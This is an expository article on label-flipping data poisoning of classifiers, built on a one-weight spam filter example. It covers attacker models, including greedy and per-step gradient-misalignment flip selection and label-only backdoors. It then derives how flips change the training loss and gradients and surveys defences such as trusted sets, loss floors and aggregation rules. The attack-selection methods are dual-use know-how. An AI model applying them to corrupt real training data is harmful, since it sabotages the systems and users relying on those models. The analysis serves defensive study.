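# Label-flipping attacks on classifiers: what the training loss and gradients reveal about their success

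## What is a label-flipping attack, and when has it succeeded?

A label-flipping attack sabotages a machine-learning model by changing some of the labels in its training data while leaving the inputs alone. The target is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. A classifier learns from labeled examples, so anyone who controls some of the labels has some control over what it learns. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, in which an adversary controls part of the training data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines label flipping as data poisoning by an adversary who can change only the training labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from attacks that alter only the inputs and attacks that alter both inputs and labels.

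Many people can change the labels in a training set but not the data itself. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) gives the examples of crowdsourced annotation and knowledge distillation (training one model on labels that another model produced), where a third party supplies labels for data it cannot change. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, add tampered annotation software and insiders at a data provider who can edit the label field but not the raw files. A spammer who opens a few thousand mail accounts and marks his own messages "not spam" is also flipping labels, if the mail provider trains on those reports.

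### A spam filter with one weight

Take a toy spam filter with a single feature: whether a message contains the word "prize". Write $x = +1$ if it does and $x = -1$ if it doesn't. The filter has one adjustable number, a weight $w$, and it computes $wx$ as the log-odds of spam, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of spam divided by the probability of not-spam. Log-odds of zero are fifty-fifty. Turning them back into a probability gives

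$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}.$$

This is binary logistic regression in almost its smallest form. A real filter has thousands of features and a weight for each.

Suppose the training set holds 200 messages, 100 of them spam. "Prize" appears in 90 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones, so a classifier that labels a message spam only when it contains the word is right about 180 of the 200.

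The standard measure of how badly the filter is doing during training is cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the label. If the label is "spam" and the filter gave spam a probability of 90%, the loss on that message is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$. If the label is "not spam" and the filter gave spam the same 90%, it gave the label only 10%, and the loss is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.303$. A confident mistake therefore produces a high loss. The training loss is the average over all 200 messages.

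The gradient is the derivative of that average with respect to the weights, so it gives the direction and steepness of the fastest rise in the loss. In the toy filter, each message contributes $(p-y)x$ to the gradient, where $y$ is 1 for the label "spam" and 0 for "not spam". Gradient descent moves the weights a small step against the gradient, recomputes it, and repeats. If training starts at $w=0$, every message gets $p=0.5$ and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. The 180 messages where the word indicates the correct label contribute $-0.5$ each, the other 20 contribute $+0.5$ each, and the average is $-0.4$. A step of size 1 raises $w$ to 0.4 and lowers the loss to 0.553. The weight settles at $w = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$, where the gradient is zero and the filter gives a "prize" message a 90% chance of being spam, which is the true share. The loss is then 0.325, and the filter classifies 90% of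 messages correctly.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also start from logistic regression, because its loss is convex (so gradient descent can't get stuck in a false minimum) and its gradient has a simple closed form. They argue that the results extend to some extent to neural networks, since most neural-network classifiers end in a layer of this type. If the earlier layers are treated as fixed during one training step, the last layer is doing logistic regression on the features they produce. This is a fair argument for one step, but the match is no longer exact over a whole run, because the earlier layers change too.

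A label flip changes $y$ to a wrong class and leaves $x$ unchanged. The flip rate $\rho$ is the share of all training labels that the attacker flips, so 20 flips among the 200 messages make $\rho = 10\%$. With more than two classes, the attacker also has to choose which wrong label to assign.

### Who picks the labels to flip

A flip rate doesn't show how the attacker chose the labels, which matters a great deal. The simplest attacker picks them at random and needs no knowledge of the model. *PACOL* (2023), a study of attacks on models that learn a series of tasks one after another, describes a method that chooses examples at random, then reverses the label if there are two classes, or shifts it by a random number of places through the list of classes if there are more. Researchers use random flips as the baseline because they look much like ordinary annotation mistakes. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi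 give their random attacker the same number of flips as their optimised one, so any extra damage must come from the choice of labels. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) likewise distinguishes the general literature on noisy labels from attacks that deliberately pick the most damaging ones.

A more capable attacker picks a fixed set of flips before training begins. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, write this as one optimisation inside another. The learner minimises the loss on the labels it receives. The attacker, anticipating this, looks for the set of $p$ flips that makes the resulting model's loss as large as possible on separate, correctly labelled data. Nobody can solve this exactly at any useful size. Their experiments train on 100 points, and there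 are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 of them. They therefore use a greedy search, which tries each remaining flip separately, retrains the model each time, keeps the flip that does the most damage, and repeats. Choosing 20 flips out of 100 this way requires 1,810 retrainings, which is feasible for a small linear classifier but not for a large network. They also assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, the loss, the features and all the training data, which they concede is unrealistic but defend as a worst case.

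El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study an attacker who chooses which labels to flip anew at every training step. The attacker controls a fraction $k$ of the batch (the examples used in one step) and may flip a fraction $b$ of the labels in that part, so $\rho = kb$. The attacker sees the current parameters and can compute the honest gradient, which is the one the true labels would give. The attacker tries to make the poisoned gradient, which the learner computes from the supplied labels, point as far away from the honest one as the budget allows. For logistic regression, when the learner simply averages the contributions of its examples, each flip changes the alignment of the two gradients by an amount that does not depend on the other flips. The attacker therefore ranks the controlled labels by this amount and flips those that reduce the alignment most. This is provably the best choice for a single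 step, but not provably the best for the whole run, because the attacker's final goal is a high loss on clean data after the last step, and the one-step rule is a tractable stand-in for that goal.

An attacker who chooses anew at each step may flip a message's label in one step and leave it alone in the next. The flip rate $\rho$ is then a rate per batch, and there may be no single corrupted dataset that an auditor could inspect afterwards. A 10% flip rate per batch is a different quantity from a 10% flip rate in a fixed dataset, so comparing them directly is risky.

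NIST describes label flipping as a simple "black-box" strategy, one that needs little or no knowledge of the model. That description fits the random attacker but not the other two, at least as the authors set them up. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest, however, that an attacker without access to the model could train a substitute and use it to choose which labels to flip.

### What counts as success

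Whether an attack worked depends on what the attacker wanted. An availability attack is meant to lower accuracy on all inputs until the model is useless. The natural measure is the fall in held-out accuracy, which is the share of correctly labelled examples, kept out of training, that the model gets right. This fall must be measured against a model trained by the same procedure on the true labels, because 85% accuracy may be a severe drop or the best the data allow. Preferably, the baseline includes several such models, because training is itself random (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi average six runs). A separate comparison, with random flips at the same rate, shows whether the attacker's choice of flips added to the damage.

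A targeted attack is meant to cause chosen errors on chosen inputs while other predictions stay correct. *GShield* (2025), a paper on federated learning (many participants train a shared model without pooling their data), describes the standard form, in which malicious participants relabel every example of one class as another, hoping that the shared model will confuse the two and otherwise work normally. The measure of success is the attack success rate, the share of the chosen inputs that the model puts in the attacker's class. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here because, as *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) points out, a class that makes up 3% of the data can lower it by at most three points, even if the model misclassifies every member. The attack success rate should also be compared with the rate for a cleanly trained model, which will make some of the same confusions.

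A backdoor is a targeted attack on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) classes backdoors as attacks on both training and testing, because the attacker corrupts the training data and later adds the trigger to inputs when the model is in use. Usually the attacker puts the trigger into training images too, but *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that flipping labels alone can install a backdoor. The attack succeeds if the model gives triggered inputs the attacker's label and stays accurate on ordinary inputs.

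None of these measures has a fixed threshold for success. A one-point fall in accuracy may count as a successful attack on a classifier that screens for cancer but not on one that sorts personal photos, so calling an attack successful always requires a judgement about the measured effect as well as the measurement itself.

Robustness here means how little a given flip rate changes the model, and reliability means whether people can depend on its predictions in use. This roughly follows NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which adopts standards-body definitions of robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" and reliability as its ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. A spam filter that always answers "not spam" is perfectly robust to label flips but useless. A filter with a backdoor can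 look robust because its average accuracy hasn't changed, yet still fail on every message that contains the trigger. Low sensitivity to flips is therefore evidence of reliability only if the model was good to begin with and sensitivity is measured on the inputs that matter.

### Four numbers that could all be "the poisoned loss"

Attackers and defenders both discuss loss as well as accuracy, but the term "poisoned loss" is ambiguous. It might mean the loss of a model trained on flipped labels, or the loss of any model scored against flipped labels. A model can be trained on clean or flipped labels and scored against either, so there are four combinations.

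Suppose an attacker flips 20 of the toy filter's 200 labels, 18 on messages where "prize" agrees with the true label and 2 on the rest, which is the average split under random choice. The word now agrees with the supplied label on 164 messages, or 82%, and training settles at $w \approx 1.52$ instead of 2.20. The average losses are as follows.

| Labels used in training | Loss against the true labels | Loss against the supplied labels |
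|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.325 | 0.501 |
| Supplied labels, 10% flipped | 0.350 | 0.471 |

"The difference between clean and poisoned loss" could mean 0.146 (bottom right minus top left), 0.121 (along the bottom row), 0.176 (along the top row) or 0.025 (down the left column). The attack shrinks the weight but leaves it positive, so the filter classifies every message as it did before, and its accuracy against the true labels is still 90%.

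The *poisoned loss* is a model's average loss on the training set, scored against the labels as supplied, including any flipped ones. The *clean loss* is the same model's average loss on the same examples, scored against the true labels. The *loss gap* is the poisoned loss minus the clean loss for the same model and examples, so for the attacked filter it is $0.471 - 0.350 = 0.121$. The *held-out clean loss* is the model's average loss on correctly labelled examples not used in training. Comparisons between two models, such as those down the left column, have to name both.

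Paudice and colleagues describe a contest in which the learner tries to lower the poisoned loss while the attacker tries to raise the held-out clean loss. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also make a clean validation loss their attacker's ultimate objective. This loss is a convenient objective because it varies smoothly where accuracy jumps, but an attack can raise it without causing more errors. If new mail follows the same pattern as the training set, the toy attack raises the held-out clean loss from 0.325 to 0.350 but causes no additional misclassifications.

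### Who can compute what

An experimenter who did the flipping knows both sets of labels and can fill in the whole table, train the comparison model, and measure accuracy and attack success directly. (Even then, "true" usually means the labels that the dataset came with, and those contain mistakes of their own.)

A defender has much less information. The training log records the poisoned loss but doesn't separate the contribution of flipped labels from that of hard examples, and the defender has no copy of the model trained on clean labels for comparison. A careful defender may have a trusted set, a small collection of examples whose labels are known to be correct. Paudice and colleagues assume one of 100 examples in their experiments, arguing that people can usually curate a small sample before a system goes live. That is enough for a rough estimate of held-out clean loss and accuracy. At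 90% accuracy, 100 examples give a standard error of three percentage points, so a fall of two or three points would be indistinguishable from noise. Unless the defender guesses the trigger, a trusted set of ordinary messages can't be used to estimate how often a backdoor fires.

The loss gap is even harder to measure, because it requires both the true and the supplied label for the same training examples. A defender could pay trusted people to relabel a random sample of the training set and estimate the gap from that. But comparing the two labels for each example already shows which supplied labels in the sample are wrong, without computing a loss.

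## How do flipped labels change the loss?

The toy spam filter's cross-entropy loss is binary logistic loss. For this loss, the loss gap has an exact formula that depends on how many labels the attacker flipped and how much higher the model scores the true labels of those examples than the flipped ones.

### One flip adds one margin

An example's margin is the log-odds that a binary classifier gives to the example's true class. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. In the attacked toy filter, whose weight settled at 1.52, a spam message containing "prize" has a margin of 1.52, and a legitimate message containing it has a margin of −1.52.

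Call the margin $m$. The classifier gives the true class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$ and the wrong class $1/(1+e^{m})$, so the example's loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ against its true label and $\ln(1+e^{m})$ against the flipped one. Since $1+e^{m}=e^{m}(1+e^{-m})$, the difference is

$$\ln(1+e^{m})-\ln(1+e^{-m})=m.$$

Flipping a label therefore adds exactly the margin to that example's loss. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) studies "linear-odd" losses, for which this difference is a fixed multiple of the margin. These include the logistic and square losses.

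Examples whose labels the attacker left alone have the same loss either way. Averaging over all $n$ training examples, with $F$ the set of flipped ones and $\bar m_F$ their mean margin,

$$\text{loss gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in F} m_i=\rho\,\bar m_F .$$

In the toy filter, 18 of the 20 flipped messages have a margin of 1.516 and the other 2 have a margin of −1.516. The mean margin is 1.213, and a tenth of that is 0.121, the difference found earlier between the two losses.

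This derivation does not depend on how the model computes its probabilities or on whether training has finished, so the identity holds exactly for a deep network with a binary output, as it does for a model with one weight. With more than two classes, the margin becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the true class's probability to the probability of the class the attacker assigned.

The gap is positive when the model, on average, favours the true labels of the flipped examples, and negative when it favours the flipped labels. If a network has learned every flipped label with 99% confidence, each of those examples has a margin of $-\ln 99=-4.60$, and at a flip rate of 10% the gap is −0.46. Because the gap depends on the average margin, its sign doesn't show how many flipped examples the model gets right. Nine flipped examples with a margin of 0.5 and one with a margin of −5 give a slightly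 negative gap, although the model predicts the true label for nine of the ten.

Patrini and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the labels affect a linear-odd training loss only through one vector, the average of the examples' features with the sign reversed for every negative label. In the toy filter this vector is a single number, the share of messages where "prize" agrees with the label minus the share where it disagrees. The attack lowered it from 0.80 to 0.64. An attacker who flipped only 16 labels, all on messages where the word agreed with the true label, would also lower it to 0.64. Both attacks would give the same training loss at every possible weight, so the learner would end up with the same filter at a flip rate of 8% instead of 10%.

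### The lowest loss that random flips allow

If the model stayed fixed, an attacker could raise the poisoned loss most by flipping the examples with the largest margins. But the learner trains on the flipped labels, which changes the margins, so the final poisoned loss depends on how far training can reduce it.

Suppose that the true classes are perfectly separable, meaning that the inputs determine the true label without any doubt, and that the attacker flips each label independently with probability $\rho$ below one half. Suppose also that the model can't memorise, so it can't fit an individual wrong label that its general rule would not predict. It can learn the true class of every input, but it has no way to tell which labels are flipped. If it gives the true class a probability $q$, its expected poisoned loss is

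$$-(1-\rho)\ln q-\rho\ln(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q=1-\rho$. Because this is the best choice at every input separately, the model gains nothing by being more confident on some inputs than on others. The lowest attainable poisoned loss is therefore

$$H(\rho)=-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)-\rho\ln\rho ,$$

which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\rho$. The clean loss at the same point is $-\ln(1-\rho)$. Both are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

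| Flip rate | Probability given to the true class | Poisoned loss | Clean loss | Loss gap | Accuracy against true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.199 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.220 | 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.500 | 0.223 | 0.277 | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 | 0.162 | 100% |

(Each figure is rounded separately, so the first gap looks off by 0.001.)

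The margin identity gives the same gaps. At a 20% flip rate, every example has a margin of $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4=1.386$, and the gap is a fifth of that, 0.277. The gap peaks at a flip rate of about 22%, then shrinks to zero at 50%, because extra flips also lower the model's confidence in the true labels.

Without flips, both losses could come arbitrarily close to zero. At a flip rate of 40%, the poisoned loss is almost as high as the 0.693 of a classifier that always gives both classes a probability of 50%, but the model still classifies every input correctly. Even a large increase in loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the attack did any damage.

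Accuracy measured against the supplied labels can mislead in the same way. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) illustrates this with eight photographs from a web-scraped chihuahua dataset, four of which show muffins. A classifier that recognises every chihuahua and rejects every muffin scores 50% on the supplied labels and 100% on the true ones.

"No damage" assumes that the user acts on whichever class is more probable. A cautious mail provider might block a message only if the filter gives spam a probability above 90%. After 20% uniform flips, the best filter never gives a probability above 80%, so it blocks nothing. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that such a threshold $t$ has to move to $t+\rho(1-2t)$, which here is 74%. Only a threshold of one half stays the same. A provider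 that knew the flip rate could make the correction, but one that didn't know about the attack would just see its filter stop working.

### Overlapping classes and more than two classes

In most real problems the classes overlap. Some legitimate messages look exactly like spam, so even perfect labels would leave some doubt. If $\eta$ is the true probability that a message with given features is spam, and flips hit both classes at the same rate, the probability that its supplied label is "spam" is

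$$\tilde\eta=(1-\rho)\,\eta+\rho\,(1-\eta).$$

In the toy filter, 90% of the messages containing "prize" are spam, and a 10% flip rate turns that into 82%. The entropy at 82% is 0.471, which equals the attacked filter's poisoned loss. So when classes overlap, the floor still exists but is no longer $H(\rho)$. More generally, Toner and Storkey (2023) prove in *Label Noise* that no model's expected loss against the flipped labels can be lower than the average entropy of those labels given the inputs. The expectation is over newly drawn data, whose labels the model has not seen.

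Because the labels were already partly unpredictable before the attack, accuracy is also below 100%, and the flips add less to the loss than in the separable case. The toy filter's accuracy is 90% with or without the attack. A 10% flip rate raises its loss floor by 0.146, from 0.325 to 0.471, whereas the same rate raises the floor in the separable problem from zero to 0.325.

Ordinary ambiguity and a label-flipping attack can produce exactly the same training loss. The toy filter trained on correct labels has a loss of 0.325 when the word indicates the wrong class for a tenth of the messages. A separable problem with a tenth of its labels flipped has the same loss on the poisoned data.

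With $C$ classes, a uniformly random flip leaves more to guess, because a wrong label could be any of the other $C-1$ classes. The floor for separable classes becomes

$$H(\rho)+\rho\ln(C-1).$$

For ten classes and a 20% flip rate, that is $0.500+0.2\times 2.197=0.940$, while the clean loss is still 0.223. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) arrive at the same expression in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, where it measures how much information a network's predictions carry about the flips once the network has memorised all of them.

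If the attacker always turns a given class into the same wrong class, the only uncertainty is whether a flip occurred, and the floor falls back to $H(\rho)$, or 0.500 in this example. Toner and Storkey show that if the flip rate is the same at every input, the floor lies between $H(\rho)$ and the uniform value, whatever wrong classes the attacker prefers. If the rate varies between inputs, the floor still cannot exceed the uniform value, but it can drop below $H(\rho)$.

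### The one-half rule

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula for $\tilde\eta$ gives

$$\tilde\eta-\tfrac12=(1-2\rho)\left(\eta-\tfrac12\right).$$

If $\rho$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\rho$ is positive, so $\tilde\eta$ and $\eta$ are on the same side of one half and the more probable class is the same before and after the attack. The calculation applies to each input separately, so $\rho$ can be a local flip rate that varies between inputs. Menon and colleagues prove this for any pattern of flips whose rate is below one half everywhere. In a binary problem, the best prediction therefore changes only where the local flip rate exceeds one half, and where the rate is exactly one half, the labels carry no information.

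The proof requires flips that don't depend on the label. This requirement hardly matters for separable classes, since each input has only one true label, but it matters a lot for overlapping ones. For example, suppose 60% of a certain kind of message is spam, and an attacker relabels a fifth of that spam as legitimate but leaves the legitimate labels unchanged. Only 48% of the supplied labels are now spam, so the best prediction changes from spam to legitimate, although the attacker flipped only 12% of the labels on these messages.

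With more than two classes, the best prediction stays correct as long as the true class remains the most common label. Toner and Storkey point out that, for uniform flips over ten classes, this holds at any flip rate below 90%. At 80%, an example keeps its true label 20% of the time and gets each wrong label about 9% of the time. The lowest possible poisoned loss is then 2.258, only slightly below the 2.303 of a uniform guess, yet in a separable problem the prediction that achieves it always picks the true class.

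The rule also shows why an attacker would want to concentrate the flips. Suppose one recognisable kind of message makes up 3% of a separable training set and the attacker flips two thirds of its labels, which is only 2% of all labels. A model flexible enough to treat those messages separately will get all of them wrong, and its lowest poisoned loss is 0.019. If the attacker had spread the same number of flips evenly across the training set, the model would make no errors, but its lowest poisoned loss would be 0.098, about five times as high.

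A trained model is rarely the best possible one, though, and flips can magnify the gap. Menon and colleagues show that when the chance of a flip doesn't depend on the true label, a classifier's excess error on true labels (its error minus the best classifier's) is at most its excess error on flipped labels times $1/(1-2\rho_{\max})$, where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate at any input. This factor is 1.67 when the highest rate is 20% and 10 when it is 45%. At 45%, a classifier one percentage point worse than the best on flipped labels could be ten points worse on true ones.

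A model that is too simple for the problem may not benefit from the rule at all. Long and Servedio constructed a problem in which a linear classifier trained with a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, does no better than random guessing after uniform flips. Menon and colleagues and Patrini and colleagues both discuss this result, and Patrini and colleagues reply that it is a worst case. For linear models, they bound how much higher the loss on the flipped labels is for the classifier trained on clean labels than for the one trained on flipped labels. With logistic loss, the bound is twice the product of the highest flip rate, the largest allowed weight and the length of their label vector. For the toy filter, with the weight capped at 2.20, the bound is 0.352 and the actual difference is 0.501 − 0.471 = 0.030. This is reassuring about the toy filter, but the bound limits a difference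 in loss rather than the number of errors, so it doesn't really answer Long and Servedio.

Flips chosen by an attacker are even more dangerous. Paudice and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 points and used a greedy attack to flip 20% of the labels. The classifier's error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. Very little of the argument that flipped labels are harmless applies in this setting.

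### Hinge loss and other losses

Those experiments also used a different loss, the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-m)$, where $m$ is now the raw score in favour of the true class instead of a log-odds. The loss is zero once the score reaches 1. A flip adds $2m$ to the loss if the score is between −1 and 1, but $1+m$ if it is higher. The change in loss is therefore not a fixed multiple of $m$, and the gap is no longer the flip rate times a mean margin. A flip still raises the loss exactly when the model favours the true label.

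The entropy floor also fails for hinge loss. With separable classes and uniform flips, the expected hinge loss is lowest at a score of exactly 1, where each flipped label has a loss of 2 and each true label has a loss of zero. At a flip rate of 20%, the poisoned loss is therefore 0.4 and the clean loss is zero. The one-half rule still holds because it depends only on the labels.

For some losses, uniform label flips don't change which model minimises the expected loss. *Mean absolute error* is $1-q$ when the model gives the supplied label a probability $q$, so in a binary problem the losses for the two possible labels add up to 1. Under uniform flips the expected poisoned loss is then $(1-2\rho)$ times the clean loss, plus $\rho$. When $\rho < 1/2$, the same model therefore minimises both, even if the class of models is too simple to fit the problem. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise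 for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves the general result for losses with this symmetry, and shows that with enough data it also holds for training on a finite sample, provided the class of models isn't too rich.

The error rate has the same symmetry. The toy filter's 10% error rate on the true labels becomes $0.8\times 10\%+10\%=18\%$ on the flipped ones, which matches the earlier count of 164 agreements out of 200. For error rates, *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) extends the result to uneven flips if some classifier in the hypothesis class makes no errors on the true labels. Cross-entropy lacks this symmetry, so the filter's weight shrank from 2.20 to 1.52.

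Researchers in this area judge a loss by the predictions it leads to, not by how much it rises. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) uses the standard definition, under which a loss is noise-tolerant if the classifier that minimizes it on flipped labels is as accurate on the true labels as the classifier that minimizes it on clean labels. Cross-entropy meets this definition in every row of the table above, even though the loss is higher.

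### Networks that can memorise

The assumption behind the floor fails for a large network, because the network can fit each flipped label individually. Toner and Storkey work through the separable binary case at a flip rate of 40%. A model that outputs the true label probabilities, without being fitted to the sampled labels, has an expected loss of 0.673. A network trained on those labels can bring its training loss to zero. The margin identity still holds at every step, but the flipped examples now have negative margins.

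A training loss well below the floor is therefore a sign of memorisation, provided the floor is known. In a small dataset, chance alone can put the loss modestly below the floor. If the attacker flips each label independently with probability 20%, the poisoned loss of the best non-memorising model has a standard deviation of about 0.055 for 100 examples and about 0.006 for 10,000.

Toner and Storkey also tested the floor on real networks. Whenever the loss on a batch fell below the floor for uniform flips, their method reversed the direction of training until the loss rose again. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% uniform flips, this raised the accuracy on true labels of a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy from 59.9% to 76.0%. Enforcing the floor helped in 82% of their comparisons. It lowered accuracy for cross-entropy on two datasets with non-uniform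 flips, as the theory predicts, because the real floor was lower there and the method stopped the loss from falling while the network still had more to learn.

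## How do flipped labels change the gradient?

Flipping a label adds the example's margin to the loss. Because training follows the gradient, the flip affects the learner through how that margin changes with the weights. In logistic regression, the margin is linear in the weights, so each flip shifts the gradient by a constant vector throughout training.

### One flip adds or subtracts one input

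Let $w$ and $x$ now be lists of weights and features, let $z = w\cdot x$ be the log-odds of spam, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the label is "spam" ($y=1$), the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, and its slope in $z$ is $-e^{-z}/(1+e^{-z}) = p-1$. If the label is "not spam" ($y=0$), the loss is $\ln(1+e^{z})$ and its slope is $p$. Both slopes equal $p-y$, and $z$ changes with the weights at the rate $x$, so the gradient for one example is $(p-y)x$. A flip replaces $y$ with $1-y$, which changes the gradient by

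$$\bigl(p-(1-y)\bigr)x-(p-y)x=(2y-1)\,x .$$

The prediction $p$ cancels out of the change in the gradient. Flipping a spam message's label therefore adds the message's feature vector to the gradient, and flipping a legitimate message's label subtracts it, whether the model is untrained, fully trained or badly wrong.

The poisoned gradient minus the honest gradient, at the same weights, is the gradient shift. Averaged over $n$ training examples with flipped set $F$, it is

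$$\text{gradient shift}=\frac1n\sum_{i\in F}(2y_i-1)\,x_i .$$

In the toy filter, 18 of the 20 flips are on messages where "prize" agrees with the true label, and each of these adds $+1$. The other two add $-1$ each, so the gradient shifts by $16/200 = 0.08$ at every value of the weight.

| Weight | Honest gradient | Poisoned gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | −0.40 | −0.32 |
| 1.52 (end of poisoned training) | −0.08 | 0 |
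| 2.20 (end of clean training) | 0 | 0.08 |

Poisoned training stops at a weight of 1.52 because the gradient on the supplied labels is zero there, although training on the true labels would still increase the weight.

The flips change the slope of the loss surface but not its curvature. For logistic regression, the loss gap is the product of the shift and the weights, here $0.08\times1.516=0.121$, which matches the gap found earlier. This product is linear in the weights, so it adds no curvature. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) relies on the same property for softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for more than two classes, where labels don't affect the matrix of second derivatives. Each class there has its own weights, and changing a label from class $a$ to class $b$ adds $x$ to the gradient for $a$ and subtracts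 it from the gradient for $b$.

In a deep network with a binary output, the gradient for one example is $(p-y)$ times the gradient of the network's log-odds, so $p$ still cancels from the change in the gradient when the label flips. But the gradient of the log-odds depends on the network's parameters, whereas in logistic regression it is just $x$. The same flipped labels can therefore push the network in different directions as training proceeds.

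### The shift is bounded

Each flip shifts the gradient by one feature vector divided by $n$, so the total shift can't be longer than the flip rate times the length of the longest flipped feature vector. An attacker who flips 5% of the labels on inputs of length 1 can move the gradient by at most 0.05.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a related bound for distributed learning, in which many workers compute gradients on their own data and a server combines them. For softmax regression with $K$ classes and non-negative features, such as pixel values, a poisoned worker's gradient differs from the average honest gradient by at most $2\sqrt K$ times the length of the longest average feature vector of any worker. This holds even if every label on the poisoned worker is wrong. The bound covers both the shift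 caused by wrong labels and some difference that would exist even with correct labels, because workers have different data.

The bound also limits the final damage. Peng and colleagues show that if the server simply averages the gradients, the squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over training, settles at a level of order $\delta^2A^2$. Here $\delta$ is the fraction of poisoned workers and $A$ is the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average. Doubling the fraction of poisoned workers therefore quadruples this error bound. The toy filter behaves similarly. The honest gradient remaining at the end of poisoned training is the shift with its sign reversed. Doubling the number of flips in the same proportions would double this gradient and so quadruple its squared length.

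Servers often defend against attacks with robust aggregators, rules that discard or limit unusual gradients, because a participant who can send any gradient could otherwise ruin the average. But when every honest worker has different data, honest gradients look unusual too. Peng and colleagues poisoned one worker in ten in softmax regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Plain averaging did best among the rules they tested when each worker held a single digit class, and clearly worst when they spread the data evenly across workers.

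They also trained small neural networks and found that the poisoned workers' gradients stayed within a limited distance of the honest average. This doesn't prove a general bound, since any finite training run has some largest distance, but it shows that the distance didn't grow very large in these experiments.

### Random flips at the start of training

At zero weights every prediction is $p=\tfrac12$. An example's gradient is then $-\tfrac12x$ for spam and $+\tfrac12x$ for a legitimate message, and a flip turns it into its exact opposite. If the attacker flips each label independently with probability $\rho$, the expected gradient is $(1-\rho)$ times the honest one plus $\rho$ times its negative:

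$$\mathbb E[\text{poisoned gradient}]=(1-2\rho)\times\text{honest gradient}.$$

The expected gradient shrinks but keeps its direction when the flip rate is below one half. A 10% flip rate changes the toy filter's expected gradient from $-0.4$ to $-0.32$, so the first training step matches one on clean labels with a 20% smaller step size. At a flip rate of one half the expected gradient is zero, and above that it reverses. The actual gradient varies around this expectation depending on which labels are flipped. With 200 messages and independent 10% flips, the shift in the toy filter's gradient has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.02.

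If a classifier starts with equal probabilities for all $C$ classes, flipping labels uniformly at rate $\rho$ multiplies the expected gradient by $1-\rho C/(C-1)$. With ten classes, this factor reaches zero at a flip rate of 90%, where the true class stops being the most common label.

The shrinkage is exact only when the model is still undecided. Write $g(w)$ for the honest gradient at weights $w$. The expected shift from uniform flips is $-2\rho\,g(0)$ at every $w$, so

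$$\mathbb E[\text{poisoned gradient at }w]=g(w)-2\rho\,g(0).$$

Uniform flips therefore add a constant push against the direction of the first clean training step. The honest gradient shrinks during training, so this push matters more over time. With several weights, $g(w)$ usually stops being parallel to $g(0)$ eventually, and the flips then change the gradient's direction as well as shortening it.

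Flips that all go the same way can change the gradient's direction from the first step. If the toy filter also has an intercept, a second weight that raises or lowers the log-odds of spam for every message alike, the honest gradient at zero weights is $(0,\,-0.4)$, with the intercept first. At a 10% flip rate, flipping 10 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, in the usual proportions, changes the gradient to $(0,\,-0.32)$. Flipping 20 spam messages instead changes it to $(0.10,\,-0.32)$, which points 17 degrees away from the honest direction and makes the filter less likely to label messages as spam.

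### Flipped labels pull harder as the model learns

Take two examples with the same input and the same true class, one correctly labelled and the other flipped. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the true class. The correctly labelled example contributes a gradient of length $(1-q)\lVert x\rVert$ and the flipped one contributes $q\lVert x\rVert$ in the opposite direction, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the feature vector. The flipped example's pull is therefore

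$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

times as strong, which is $e^m$ for an example with margin $m$.

| Probability given to the true class | Pull of one correct label | Pull of one flipped label | Ratio | Flipped labels' share of the total pull at ρ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 | 83% |

(The pulls are in units of $\lVert x\rVert$, and the last column assumes that all inputs are alike up to sign.)

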